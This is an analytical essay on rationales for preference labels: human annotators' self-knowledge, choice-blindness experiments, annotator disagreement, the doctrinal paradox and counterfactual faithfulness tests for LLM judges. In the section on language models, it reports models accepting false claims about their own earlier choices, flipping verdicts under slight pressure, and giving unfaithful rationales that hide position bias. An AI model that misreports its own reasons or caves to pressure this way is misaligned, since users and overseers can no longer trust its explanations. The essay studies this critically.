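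*Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) describes a project whose annotators could label sentences positive, negative or neutral. The researchers included the neutral option because they did not want to make people give reasons for a sentiment they did not see. The paper also notes that researchers usually build datasets of rationales by giving people the correct label and asking them to explain it. Such reasons cannot be the annotators' own in the sense the proposal needs, because the annotators didn't choose the label. HelpSteer's annotators explained their own choices, but when Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained a judge on these explanations, they moved the verdict to the end, so that what people had probably written to defend a choice became reasoning that led to one.

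### Whether asking for reasons improves the labels

Wang, Liu and colleagues claim that asking annotators for reasons makes them consider the context and the trade-offs more carefully, which leads to more reliable labels. The claim is plausible, but in the HelpSteer3 work cited as support, Wang, Zeng and colleagues did not compare labels collected with and without reasons. They credit the high agreement among their annotators to strict recruitment, quality control and the filtering described above. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues say they collected justifications to make the data easier to interpret.

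Other changes also made the original HelpSteer2 ratings much more consistent. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, measured agreement on helpfulness with a weighted kappa, on which 1 again means perfect agreement. Kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after they clarified the guidelines for difficult cases, kept the three closest of up to five ratings and had people review every annotation. Dropping the pairs with the most disagreement raised it to 0.791. In all, they and their contractor excluded about half of the annotations.

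There is better evidence from another task. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate how relevant web pages were to search topics and to give a rationale for each rating. Over 10,000 judgements, they found that asking for rationales made the ratings more reliable. However, whether a page is relevant to a topic is closer to a question with a right answer than whether a necklace answer should be long.

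Reasons can also improve labels by exposing careless annotators. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) asked for a written reason on 28% of annotations. It removed annotators who repeatedly gave poor reasons, pasted in text, or seemed to be using AI tools. Across all its checks, it removed more than 350 people. This method works even if the reasons are wrong about what caused the choices, because a relevant reason still shows that someone has read the responses. Asking for reasons could therefore improve the labels without making the reasons a good standard for rationales.

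### What people know about why they chose

For decades, psychologists have doubted people's explanations of their own choices. In the 1970s, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to compare four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions* that nobody mentioned position, and people instead described differences they thought they had perceived.

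Those explanations were neither grounded nor faithful, since the differences did not exist and position had influenced the choice. They may still have been honest. Perhaps people looked from left to right and the last pair really did seem finer to them. "It seemed finer" would then be an accurate description of their impression, but not of the stockings or of what caused the impression. Many rationales for creative writing also report impressions, so an annotator can be right about how a poem struck her and wrong about why.

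A more direct test is to compare the weights people say they use with weights fitted to their choices. Ana might say how much she takes off for length and how much she adds for each factor. After she has compared a few hundred pairs, a statistician can find the weights that best reproduce her choices and check them against the ones she stated. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed studies of this kind in 1971 and concluded that people tend to overestimate how much they rely on minor factors and underestimate how much they rely on a few major ones. Reilly and Doherty later found that many people could recognise their own fitted weights among other people's, so they may know more about their weights than they can put into numbers. If annotators are similar, a typical rationale might list four considerations when one or two decided the choice, which would be misleading even if all four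 were genuine.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested people's explanations without estimating any weights. They had people choose between two faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one and asked for reasons. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In the rest, they often gave detailed and confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In a later study, researchers secretly changed people's answers to moral questions, and people noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

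### Swapped choices in preference annotation

Wu tried the same trick on people doing preference annotation. He recruited 50 paid participants through Prolific, and each compared 20 pairs of short responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset of preference labels released by Anthropic. For each pair, participants saw the conversation and both responses side by side and selected the better one. After ten of these choices, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. In four of those ten cases, it was the response the participant had rejected. The page never showed the other response or whether the displayed one had been A or B.

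Participants failed to point out 91.0% of the 200 swaps (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%). Thirty-nine of the 50 participants detected none of their four swaps. Participants' justifications for swapped responses were about as long as the ordinary ones and took about as much time to write. Wu then sorted all 200 justifications for swapped responses by which response their content matched.

| Type of justification | Number | Share | Example |
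|---|---|---|---|
| Detected: says that this is not the chosen response | 18 | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Recall: matches the response the participant chose | 69 | 34.5% | Praises details about Columbus that only the chosen response has |
| Accepted: matches the swapped response | 42 | 21.0% | Praises a list of steps that only the swapped response has |
| Generic: would fit either response | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

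In one accepted case, the question was why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The participant chose a response explaining that Venus shines as a bright star in the morning and people came to associate it with the Devil. The page then showed the other response, which describes Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised it for "specific and accurate information" and pointed to the claim about brightness. This part of the rationale is grounded, because the claim appears in the displayed response, but it cannot be faithful, because the claim does not appear in the response the participant chose.

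Only the 21% of justifications in the accepted group clearly show people making up reasons for a choice they did not make. The 34.5% in the recall group are more favourable to the proposal. These participants were looking at the wrong response but still wrote about the one they had picked, which suggests that they had formed a reason by the time they chose and remembered it. That reason may not have caused the choice, but they did not invent it afterwards to suit the text in front of them. The generic justifications are not evidence either way, because "I like it" could apply to either response.

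Some participants may have noticed a swap and kept quiet. Eleven people objected to at least one swap during the task, and nine others described the manipulation only in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu argues that this silence makes no difference to a project that collects only labels, because a silent annotator leaves the same record as one who noticed nothing. But it does matter for judging reasons. If someone sees that the page is wrong and writes something anyway, perhaps to finish the task and get paid, her compliance doesn't show that she doesn't know why she made her choice.

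The preferences may also have been weak. Participants agreed with the existing labels on these pairs only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An annotator who can hardly choose between two responses can easily find something good to say about either, and the additive model predicts that she would. Participants did not rate how strongly they preferred a response, so the study cannot show whether they would defend a response they had clearly disliked.

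It is also one small study, and language models did much of the sorting, although people checked the results. Many annotation projects keep both responses on screen throughout, which would make a swap easier to notice. HelpSteer's annotators had to name the better response by number and nearly always discussed both, so a swap would have contradicted what was in front of them. The 91% figure therefore isn't an estimate of how often HelpSteer's reasons are wrong.

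Nobody swaps choices in a normal annotation project, so this is only indirect evidence about ordinary reasons. If people can write a fluent justification for a response they rejected, then writing one does not require access to the cause of the choice. An annotator might write an ordinary justification the same way, by looking at the chosen response and working out what could be good about it. This will often give the right answer, because the features that made her choose the response are still there. But it would leave her with much less special authority than the proposal assumes, in roughly the position of a friend who knows her tastes and can see which response she picked.

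### The same test on language models

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models to see whether model judges would avoid the problem. The models included GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, all older than the strongest judges available now. Each model compared 200 pairs of responses, picking one from each pair and explaining why. Wu then congratulated the model on having preferred the other response and asked what made that response stronger. The model could still see its first answer in the conversation.

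Nine of the models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 called a response "unhelpful and repetitive" and then, after the false claim, praised the same response for being focused and clear.

To check whether the models that noticed were just reading back their own reasons, Wu repeated the test with models that at first gave only their choice. DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting 1.5% of the false claims to accepting 51.7%. This was the most dramatic result, but only four of the fifteen models became significantly more likely to accept the claim. One became less likely, and six still caught nearly all the false claims.

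Most of the models switched their choice when Wu described it correctly but told them in one sentence that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider. The median switching rate across the thirteen models with usable data was 91.4%, even though the median model almost never misremembered its choice.

Wu also reports that models were more likely to accept a false claim when their initial preference was weak. He measured strength by whether the model had picked the same response as the human label. This is a poor substitute for the model's confidence, because a model could be very sure of a choice that the annotator disagreed with.

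These results provide little evidence about whether a model's first rationale was true, because a model can catch the false claim by finding its earlier answer in the conversation. Researchers test whether a rationale is faithful separately, by changing the responses or looking inside the model. The results do show that asking a judge to explain itself again is a bad way to check its reasons, since the wording of the question can change the answer.

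### Reasons worked out before choosing

In all the swap experiments, people gave their reasons after choosing. A defender of the proposal can reply that reasons worked out beforehand are different. Suppose Ana has read both necklace responses and hasn't made up her mind. She notices that the user asked a simple question, decides that a long answer would waste their time, and picks the short one. She doesn't have to guess at a hidden cause when she writes this down, because the thought was part of how she chose.

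Ana may not have had a settled view about length until she thought about it. Slovic and Lichtenstein argue that people often construct their preferences when asked for them, rather than looking up ones they already have. If Ana did that, her reason helped to create the preference it explains. She would also have an authority that an observer lacks, because she can decide to penalise length, while an observer can only predict that she will. Her decision still has to affect what she does. If she happily picks a 356-word answer to the next simple question, she has either changed her mind or never really held that standard.

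Reasons given after a choice can also shape later preferences. Johansson and colleagues found that people who were handed a photo of the face they had not chosen went on to prefer that face in later choices, and a similar experiment with political attitudes shifted how people intended to vote. An annotator who invents a reason for a choice may therefore come to believe it and act on it, so a reason that was wrong about her first choice could correctly explain later ones.

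The defender's reply also assumes that the annotator's reasoning influenced her choice. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that people reach moral judgements quickly and automatically, and that most of their conscious reasoning justifies a judgement they have already made. An annotator comparing two chatbot responses could do the same. She might prefer one at a glance, then spend a minute building a case for it before recording the choice she had already made.

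HelpSteer's procedure falls somewhere in between. Annotators wrote their preference reasons to justify a ranking, but they had already scored each response on five qualities. Someone who gave one response a low score for correctness and then wrote that it lost because of an error may well be describing how she decided. Preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference have a correlation of 0.90 with the helpfulness scores. But when two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Something other than that score must have decided those choices, perhaps one of the other qualities or something the form did not ask about.

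Working out reasons before choosing may also make the choice worse. In an experiment that Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler published in 1991, students rated strawberry jams. Those who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam gave ratings that agreed less with those of expert tasters than students who had just tasted the jams did. The usual explanation is that people who have to give reasons rely too heavily on whatever is easy to put into words.

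This is a problem for both sides. If the explanation is right, the reasons changed what the students preferred, which supports the defender's claim that reasons given first can help to form a preference. But the resulting preferences were worse by the experimenters' standard, agreement with experts, which is not available for the necklace pair unless someone can identify Hume's critics. Wilson and several colleagues later used a standard that suits matters of taste better, the students' later satisfaction with their choice. Students who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less happy with it a few weeks later than those who had not.

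A similar effect in preference annotation would favour qualities that are easy to name, such as length, numbered lists and factual detail, over tone or rhythm. HelpSteer's 50-word limit and its rule against vague statements could strengthen this bias. Chatbot users normally read an answer without writing down what is good about it, so labels from annotators who had to reason first might predict users' reactions less well, even if the reasons explained the labels perfectly. However, the experiments were small and used jam and posters, and annotators who compare long factual answers may benefit from stopping to think.

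In a direct test, researchers would randomly assign annotators to write their reasons before choosing, after choosing or not at all, and later show them the same pairs with the named fault removed. If Ana had said that the long response lost because of its length, she would see it cut to a reasonable length and choose again. If annotators who wrote their reasons first changed their choices in the way their reasons implied more often than those who wrote them afterwards, that would be good evidence that reasons worked out in advance do more to explain choices. Wu recommends having annotators state their criteria before they choose, but all his participants chose first, so his experiment does not show whether this would help.

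## When annotators disagree about the better response

Even if annotators know their own reasons, a majority label comes from several people's votes, and often someone else on the panel chose the other response. "The majority's reasons" could mean the reasons of those who voted with the majority, or the reasons that most of the panel accept. These can differ, and neither has to form one coherent rationale.

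### How often annotators divide, and over what

Zhang and colleagues found disagreement on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, not counting cases where every preference was slight. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. The weighted kappa is only 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's creators reported much higher agreement, but they measured it after dropping the ratings and pairs on which people disagreed most.

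To find out what people disagree about, Zhang and colleagues read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
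| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| One kind of refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's Harmless dataset, which probably explains why refusals matter so much more there. Each column adds up to just over 160%, so a divided pair has about 1.6 causes on average. A rationale that mentions only length will often leave out another cause of the disagreement.

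The researchers inferred these causes by reading the pairs themselves, without asking the annotators. Their agreement on the exact set of causes for a pair was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. The samples are also small enough that any of the larger percentages could be off by about ten points, though even then style would account for much more disagreement than mistakes do. But a researcher who sees that one response is much longer and concludes that length divided the annotators is doing roughly what Wu's participants did, looking at the text and working out what could have mattered.

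The pairs with errors are different from the rest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an error may be hard to spot, or that people may disagree about how much it matters. If one annotator missed the error, the panel's split doesn't show a difference in taste, and a rationale that treats both sides as equally well informed would be mistaken.

### Scores for divided pairs

A single score for each response has no obvious way to represent disagreement between annotators. One of the reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained predicts HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 helpfulness scores. When annotators agreed about which response was better, the model scored one response 1.57 points above the other on average. The average gap was still 1.34 points when some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. It fell to 0.86 on pairs that most annotators considered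 tied. Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern for Bradley-Terry models, with nearly as large a gap when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even when they trained on every annotator's label.

A chatbot trained with such scores gets about the same reward for pleasing one side of a divided panel as for pleasing a panel that agrees. Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to predict a distribution of rewards for each response. Their mean-variance model outputs two numbers for response A, an average reward μ_A and a spread σ_A. It treats the difference between the rewards of two responses as normally distributed:

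r_A − r_B ~ Normal(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

The first term in the brackets is the mean and the second is the variance. During training, ρ is larger when more annotators marked the pair as a tie, because people tend to give similar responses similar scores. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. The researchers train the model so that the probabilities of these outcomes match the shares of annotators who gave each label.

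Suppose the two responses have the same average reward. If the standard deviation of the difference in reward is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of annotators will call a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only about 20% will call a tie and about 23% will significantly prefer each response. A Bradley-Terry model would give each response a 50% chance of being preferred in both cases.

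For HelpSteer2, the researchers also trained a model that predicts how likely annotators are to give a response each score from 1 to 5. They treated a high combined chance of a 1 or a 5 as a sign that the response is divisive.

They used AUROC to test whether the models could tell divided pairs from agreed ones. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing gets 0.5. For ordinary reward models, they counted a small gap between the two responses' scores as a sign of division, and every one of these models did slightly worse than guessing. On MultiPref, the mean-variance model raised AUROC from 0.458 to 0.615. On HelpSteer2, the model that predicts the five scores reached 0.648, against 0.489 for the best ordinary model. The mean-variance model also predicted individual annotators' choices as well as the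 ordinary models did, at about 66% on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.65 is weak, since it ranks the wrong pair first about a third of the time. The extra number also doesn't show why annotators disagree. A wide spread could come from disagreement over length, a refusal, or an error that only some annotators noticed, and a rationale would have to treat each of these differently.

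Generative judges write reasons, but they also tend to pick a winner when annotators are divided. Zhang and colleagues tested a widely used judge prompt on pairs with different levels of annotator agreement, and the judge named a winner about as often on divided pairs as on agreed ones. On divided pairs where one response complied with the request and the other refused, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time, the refusal 18% and a tie 13%. When both responses refused, it tended to prefer refusals that suggested a solution over ones that simply said the model could not help.

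Judges also seem to prefer responses that cover several possible meanings of an unclear prompt over responses that ask the user to clarify. In a separate test, the first kind averaged 8.48 out of 10 and the second 6.94. The researchers then used their HelpSteer2 model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. In 21 of these, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and WildBench's judge always preferred the response that complied. In six others, a model had asked for clarification, and it lost in five of them.

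The reasons such a judge gives may describe the responses accurately. If it writes that the answer covering several meanings is more complete, it is probably right. But someone who would have preferred a quick clarifying question could accept the whole rationale and still disagree with the verdict.

### When the majority's reasons contradict its verdict

Suppose three annotators, Dina, Emil and Farah, use the same rule for the necklace pair. The long response is better if it is clearer than the short one and not too long. Otherwise the short response is better. They answer as follows.

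| | Is the long response clearer? | Is its length acceptable? | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | yes | yes | long |
| Emil | yes | no | short |
| Farah | no | yes | short |
| Majority | yes | yes | short |

Two of the three annotators think the long response is clearer, and two think its length is acceptable. Under the rule they all accept, the long response should win, but two of them chose the short one. A rationale that combines the majority's views on clarity and length with the majority's verdict contradicts itself, even though no annotator made a mistake in reasoning.

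This is known as the doctrinal paradox, which legal scholars first noticed in courts. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour breached it. The judges vote in the same pattern as Dina, Emil and Farah. If the court counts votes on liability, the defendant is not liable. If it counts votes on the two legal questions and applies the rule to the results, the defendant is liable. List and Pettit call the first method conclusion-driven and the second premise-driven.

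Preference datasets use the conclusion-driven method, because they record a vote on the better response and leave the reasons to each annotator. Anyone who wants to add a rationale afterwards has three options. They can switch to the premise-driven method, but then the rationale supports the long response and they have to overrule the label. They can give no reasons. Or they can keep the label and reject one of the majority's premises so that the rationale supports it. A generative judge trained only to match labels might well do the last of these without anyone noticing. It could write that the short response wins because the long one is too long, which is consistent with the label but contradicts what two of the three annotators think about length.

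Emil and Farah would both accept one reason for preferring the short response, that the long response is either no clearer or too long. This is true by their standards, but it hardly explains anything, and a reader would reasonably ask which one applies.

The contradiction can arise in an ordinary panel. If each of the three annotators answered both questions by tossing a coin, 6 of the 64 equally likely sets of answers, about 9%, would produce it. But a majority accepts both premises in only 16 of the 64, so the verdict contradicts the accepted premises in 6 cases out of 16. With three questions, it does so in 42 of the 64 cases where a majority accepts every premise. Real answers are unlikely to be independent, because someone who likes a response will tend to rate it well on everything, and this should make the contradiction less common. We could count how often it happens with a dataset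 that recorded each annotator's choice and her separate opinions on clarity, length and so on.

A cleverer voting method won't fully solve the problem. List and Pettit proved that the paradox is an instance of a general impossibility. They start with two or more people who judge a set of claims that includes at least two separate claims, P and Q, the combined claim "P and Q", and its denial. Each person's judgements are complete (for every claim, she accepts either it or its denial), consistent (she never accepts both) and deductively closed (she accepts whatever follows from the things she accepts). List and Pettit then ask for a method of combining these into group judgements that also have those properties. It should satisfy three conditions:

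- It works for every possible combination of rational individual judgements.
- It gives the same result if the same judgements come from different members of the group.
- It decides every claim in the same way, using only what people think about that claim.

No method can meet all of these demands. Majority voting on each claim satisfies the three conditions, but it can make the group's judgements inconsistent, as the example shows. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, describes this theorem as the first of many such results.

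Each condition can be given up, but doing so has a drawback. The premise-driven method gives up the third, because the group works out the verdict from other votes instead of voting on it directly. Letting one annotator decide everything gives up the second, which amounts to adopting one person's reasons as the standard for everybody. List (2002) gives up the first in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*. He proves that the paradox disappears if people's judgements have a property he calls unidimensional alignment, which means that people can be lined up so that, for every claim, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. If annotators differ only in how much they like detail, they may well line up like this, from those who want the least to those who want the most. Dina, Emil and Farah can't be lined up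 this way. Dina would have to stand in the middle to separate the two people who find the long response clearer from the one who doesn't, and the two who accept its length from the one who doesn't. But she is the only one who prefers the long response, so the two people who disagree with her would be on either side of her.

The theorem is about yes-or-no judgements, so another way to avoid the problem is to average numbers. In the additive model, Ana takes off 0.5 points per hundred words and Ben takes off 0.1, which averages 0.3. An annotator with this average weight would take off about 0.9 points for the long response's extra words and add 1.0 for its extra factors, so she would prefer it by about 0.1 points. Her reasons and her verdict always agree, because the totals are sums. But her reasons match neither Ana's nor Ben's. She would say that the two responses were nearly equal and that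 the extra factors just made up for the length, whereas Ana and Ben each had a clear preference. Averaging also assumes that a point means the same to Ana as to Ben, which can't be checked from the choices a reward model is trained on.

### Agreement on the label, disagreement on the reasons

Annotators can all choose the same response and still have no reason in common. In List and Pettit's second example, three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. All of them would accept this if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each thinks that a different one of these conditions isn't met, so they all vote against the measure, even though each condition has the support of two of the three employees.

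In preference annotation, the same division would produce a label that looks clean. Suppose the three questions are whether the long necklace response is clearer, whether its extra factors are useful and whether its length is acceptable, and each annotator answers no to a different question and yes to the other two. All three choose the short response, and the record doesn't distinguish this pair from one on which they chose it for the same reason. Whichever annotator's reason becomes the rationale, the other two would disagree with it.

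Selecting pairs on which everyone agrees therefore helps rationales less than it helps labels. For example, the creative-writing test set that Wang, Liu and colleagues built includes only pairs with unanimous labels, but the annotators may have had different reasons for their choices. The same problem affects the randomly picked justifications in HelpSteer2-Preference. Other projects resolve conflicts between reasons by editing, either merging the reasons or discarding some of them. Asking every annotator for a short reason, even when they agree on the label, would show how often they choose the same label for different reasons.

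### Pairs with more than one acceptable verdict

A single annotator may also think that more than one verdict is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy and attribute it to ambiguity, where context is missing, and to vagueness, where the instructions don't fully define the quality people are rating. The necklace prompt has both, since it doesn't say who the gift is for and "better" could mean quicker to read or more useful.

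Most rating forms ask for one answer. Guerdan and colleagues compare this with asking people to mark every answer that could reasonably apply, which they call a response set. Suppose 20% of annotators think only the long response could reasonably be called better, 50% think only the short one could, and 30% would accept either. If the last group splits evenly when it has to choose, 35% of annotators will pick the long response and 65% the short one. But 50% would have accepted the long response as better, and 80% would have accepted the short one.

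We can't infer annotators' response sets from the recorded choices. The same 35–65 split would result if 35% firmly preferred the long response and 65% firmly preferred the short one. It would also result if everyone would accept either, and 65% happened to choose the short response because it came second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that one can recover response sets from forced choices only when the task is "fully specified", meaning that the instructions tell people which option to choose when several seem right. A tie option can do this if it is clearly defined. If one annotator uses it only for responses of exactly equal quality and another uses it whenever she can't decide, the ties will be as hard to interpret as the choices.

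The distinction affects which judges look good. Guerdan and colleagues asked commercial language models for both single ratings and response sets on eleven tasks, covering qualities such as relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. The models differed widely in how they settled cases where they thought more than one rating was reasonable. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's single ratings, and Mistral Small came seventh of eight. When the researchers compared response sets instead, Mistral Small came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 30% less consistent with human decisions about what to filter out. In the published version, they tested nine models and found that a judge chosen the standard way could perform up to 31% worse.

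These figures depend on simulated response sets, because the datasets contained only a single rating from each person. The researchers varied the chance that someone who chose one rating would also have accepted the other. Until this chance reached about 20 to 30%, comparing response sets did only slightly better than the best standard measure, which compares the full spread of human ratings with the judge's. The advantage of comparing response sets therefore depends heavily on how often real annotators would accept either rating, which the study doesn't measure. The tasks also involved rating single texts, although the framework covers choices between two responses.

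When four annotators split evenly between two responses, they may have firm and opposite tastes, or each could have chosen either one. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues) draws a similar distinction between prompts that allow several correct answers and responses that people can't tell apart. A rationale that explains why readers who want detail prefer the long response fits the first kind of panel, but for the second it would describe a conflict that doesn't exist.

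MultiPref records whether each preference is slight or significant, which helps a little. Its annotators disagree on 39% of pairs. About 28% of those (11% of all pairs) have significant preferences on both sides, so at least these disagreements probably reflect firm views. For the others, someone would have to ask the annotators whether they would also have accepted the opposite verdict.

### What a judge could write about a divided pair

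Suppose a judge has to explain its verdict on the necklace pair, and most of the annotators chose the short response. It could write one of three things:

1. "The short response is better, because a simple question deserves a short answer."
2. "People who want a quick answer will prefer the short response. People who are still deciding what to buy will prefer the long one, because it covers more factors."
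3. "The two responses are tied."

One option is to write a single rationale for the majority's preference. This is the simplest to train on because the rationale goes with a single label. If more people prefer the short response, a chatbot that gives short answers will please more users, so a developer who can offer only one style may have good reason to choose short answers. But calling the short response better leaves out that this depends on the reader. An accurate rationale would be that more readers want a short answer.

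The majority view in a small panel is an unreliable guide to what most annotators prefer. If 60% of all potential annotators prefer the short response, a random panel of three will have a majority for the long one about 35% of the time. With five annotators, the chance is still about 32%. If the majority's reasons set the standard, the correct rationale for the same pair would therefore depend partly on who happened to be on the panel.

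The second option gives a rationale for each camp. The rationales make conditional claims, so they can be right about both Ana and Ben. This option also avoids the contradiction in the majority's reasons, because it doesn't combine the annotators' opinions into one view. It seems the best option for pairs that divide people by taste, but it is much harder to check. A three-to-one split doesn't show whether the fourth person has a lasting preference for detail or just misread a response. Finding out requires many choices by the same person, which the datasets do contain. MultiPref's annotators labelled an average of 225 pairs each, and HelpSteer2's about 75. One could then test a camp's rationale by checking whether it predicts that camp's choices on other pairs.

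Annotators who prefer the same response may also have different reasons, as Emil and Farah do. In principle, a judge could write a rationale for each reason, but with enough annotators this becomes a list of every reason anyone might have, and gives readers little idea which considerations matter most.

Zhang and colleagues favour something closer to the third option. They say an ideal evaluator would treat a pair as a tie when preferences are likely to diverge, and they recommend leaving such pairs out of general benchmarks. This would stop benchmarks from penalising chatbots that consistently refuse or ask for clarification in doubtful cases. In training, a Bradley-Terry model that learns from a tie pulls the two scores together, so that pair does not push the chatbot towards either style.

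As an explanation, though, "tied" could mean that hardly anyone minds which response they get, or that half the readers will be annoyed either way. These cases correspond to the narrow and wide spreads in the mean-variance model. The researchers' ordinary reward models performed worse than chance at finding divided pairs partly because a small gap between scores is a better sign of indifference than of division. A judge that declares a tie should therefore specify whether readers are indifferent or divided, and if they are divided, it ends up giving a reason for each camp anyway.

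A tie or a pair of rationales can also be too generous to one side. In MultiPref, annotators disagreed about two responses to a prompt asking for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response says there are none, and the other lists some. An annotator who rejected the list probably meant that it was bad advice for anyone, so presenting her view as the taste of one camp changes her claim. Whether she is right depends on what physical punishment does to animals and whether it is wrong to hurt them, and counting annotators can't settle either question.

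## Faithfulness to what moved the judge

Which necklace response is better may be a matter of taste, with no fact to settle it, but there can still be a fact about why a particular judge chose the short one. The judge might have chosen it for its length, its tone or its position on the page, and a researcher can investigate which without deciding which response is better. This makes faithfulness an attractive standard for subjective pairs, where other standards have trouble.

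Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) is the most influential account of faithfulness. They trace the term back to 1985 and warn that researchers often confuse an explanation's faithfulness to how the model reached its prediction with its plausibility. In their example, a court uses a model to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be worse than none if the judge believes it shows how the model reached its prediction.

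One of their guidelines is that people should not grade faithfulness by how good an explanation seems, because anyone who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model and would not need an explanation. Another is that tests should not rely on the right answers, because a wrong prediction needs a faithful explanation as much as a right one does. A test of faithfulness therefore doesn't need a preference label, so it doesn't matter if annotators disagree. Ana's reasons also can't be used to test whether the explanations of a judge trained on her labels are faithful, even if she knows her reasons perfectly, because the judge may have learned to make the same choices for different reasons.

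### A counterfactual definition

One way to make faithfulness testable is to ask what the judge would have done if things had been different. On this definition, a rationale is faithful if:

1. changing the factor it names would change the verdict, and
2. changing any factor it does not name would leave the verdict the same.

The first condition rules out reasons that played no part, and the second rules out omissions. Ana's rationale that the long necklace response lost because of its length meets both. It would have won if the two responses had been the same length, and it would still have lost if they had contained the same number of factors.

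The word "changing" needs a limit, though. If the long response had offered eight extra factors instead of five, Ana would have preferred it by 0.1 points, although her rationale does not mention factors. Almost any feature can reverse a verdict if someone exaggerates it enough. A more sensible test removes an existing difference by making the responses equal on one feature and leaving the rest unchanged. Two responses can't both come first, so the test for position is to swap them.

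Changing one factor at a time is harder in real text, because cutting the necklace response to 53 words would also remove most of its advice. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a common method called erasure, in which researchers delete the parts of the input cited as important in an explanation and check whether the decision changes. They can also delete the parts cited as unimportant and check that the decision stays the same. These tests correspond roughly to the two conditions. Jacovi and Goldberg report, without endorsing it, the method's assumption that each part contributes independently. Sibley's examples of features that matter only in combination are a good reason to doubt this assumption.

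The second condition also covers an unlimited number of factors. A test can show that a rationale left something out, but passing the test shows only that the factors tested made no difference.

### When position decides the verdict

Position is the easiest factor to test, because swapping the order of two responses does not change their wording. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most of the model judges it tested favoured the first answer.

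Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of replies to people who are upset, seeing each pair in both orders. On 82 pairs it picks the same reply both times. On the other 18 it picks whichever reply comes first. Its rationale is always that the chosen reply has a warmer tone.

Leaving out position is harmless for the 82 pairs where swapping the replies does not change the verdict. In the other 18, the swap changes the verdict, so a rationale that cites only tone fails the second condition. Tone may still have influenced the verdict in those pairs. For example, the judge might give 0.3 points to whichever reply comes first and 0.2 points to reply A for its warmer tone.

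| | A comes first | B comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of tone | A +0.2 | A +0.2 |
| Effect of position | A +0.3 | B +0.3 |
| Verdict | A by 0.5 | B by 0.1 |

When A comes first, tone and position both favour it, and either would have been enough. The rationale "A has a warmer tone" is then true but incomplete. When B comes first, the judge picks B because position outweighs tone, and the rationale "B has a warmer tone" is false by the judge's own scoring. This happens in one of the two orders for each of the 18 pairs. If the judge saw each pair once, with the replies in random order, we would expect it to pick the reply it scores as colder in about nine pairs.

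A faithful rationale for these 18 verdicts would say that the judge chose the reply at least partly because it came first. Like Carla's cursor, this explains the choice but is no reason to think the reply is better, so no trainer would accept it. "A has a warmer tone" may be a good reason to prefer A even when it did not decide the verdict. A rationale can therefore be faithful without being correct, and vice versa. A developer who rewards faithfulness would reward the judge for mentioning position, while one who rewards correctness would penalise it.

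Rewarding the judge for mentioning position also doesn't correct the bad verdict. It would be better to treat the mention as a sign of bias and remove the cause, for example by judging every pair in both orders and recording a tie when the verdicts conflict.

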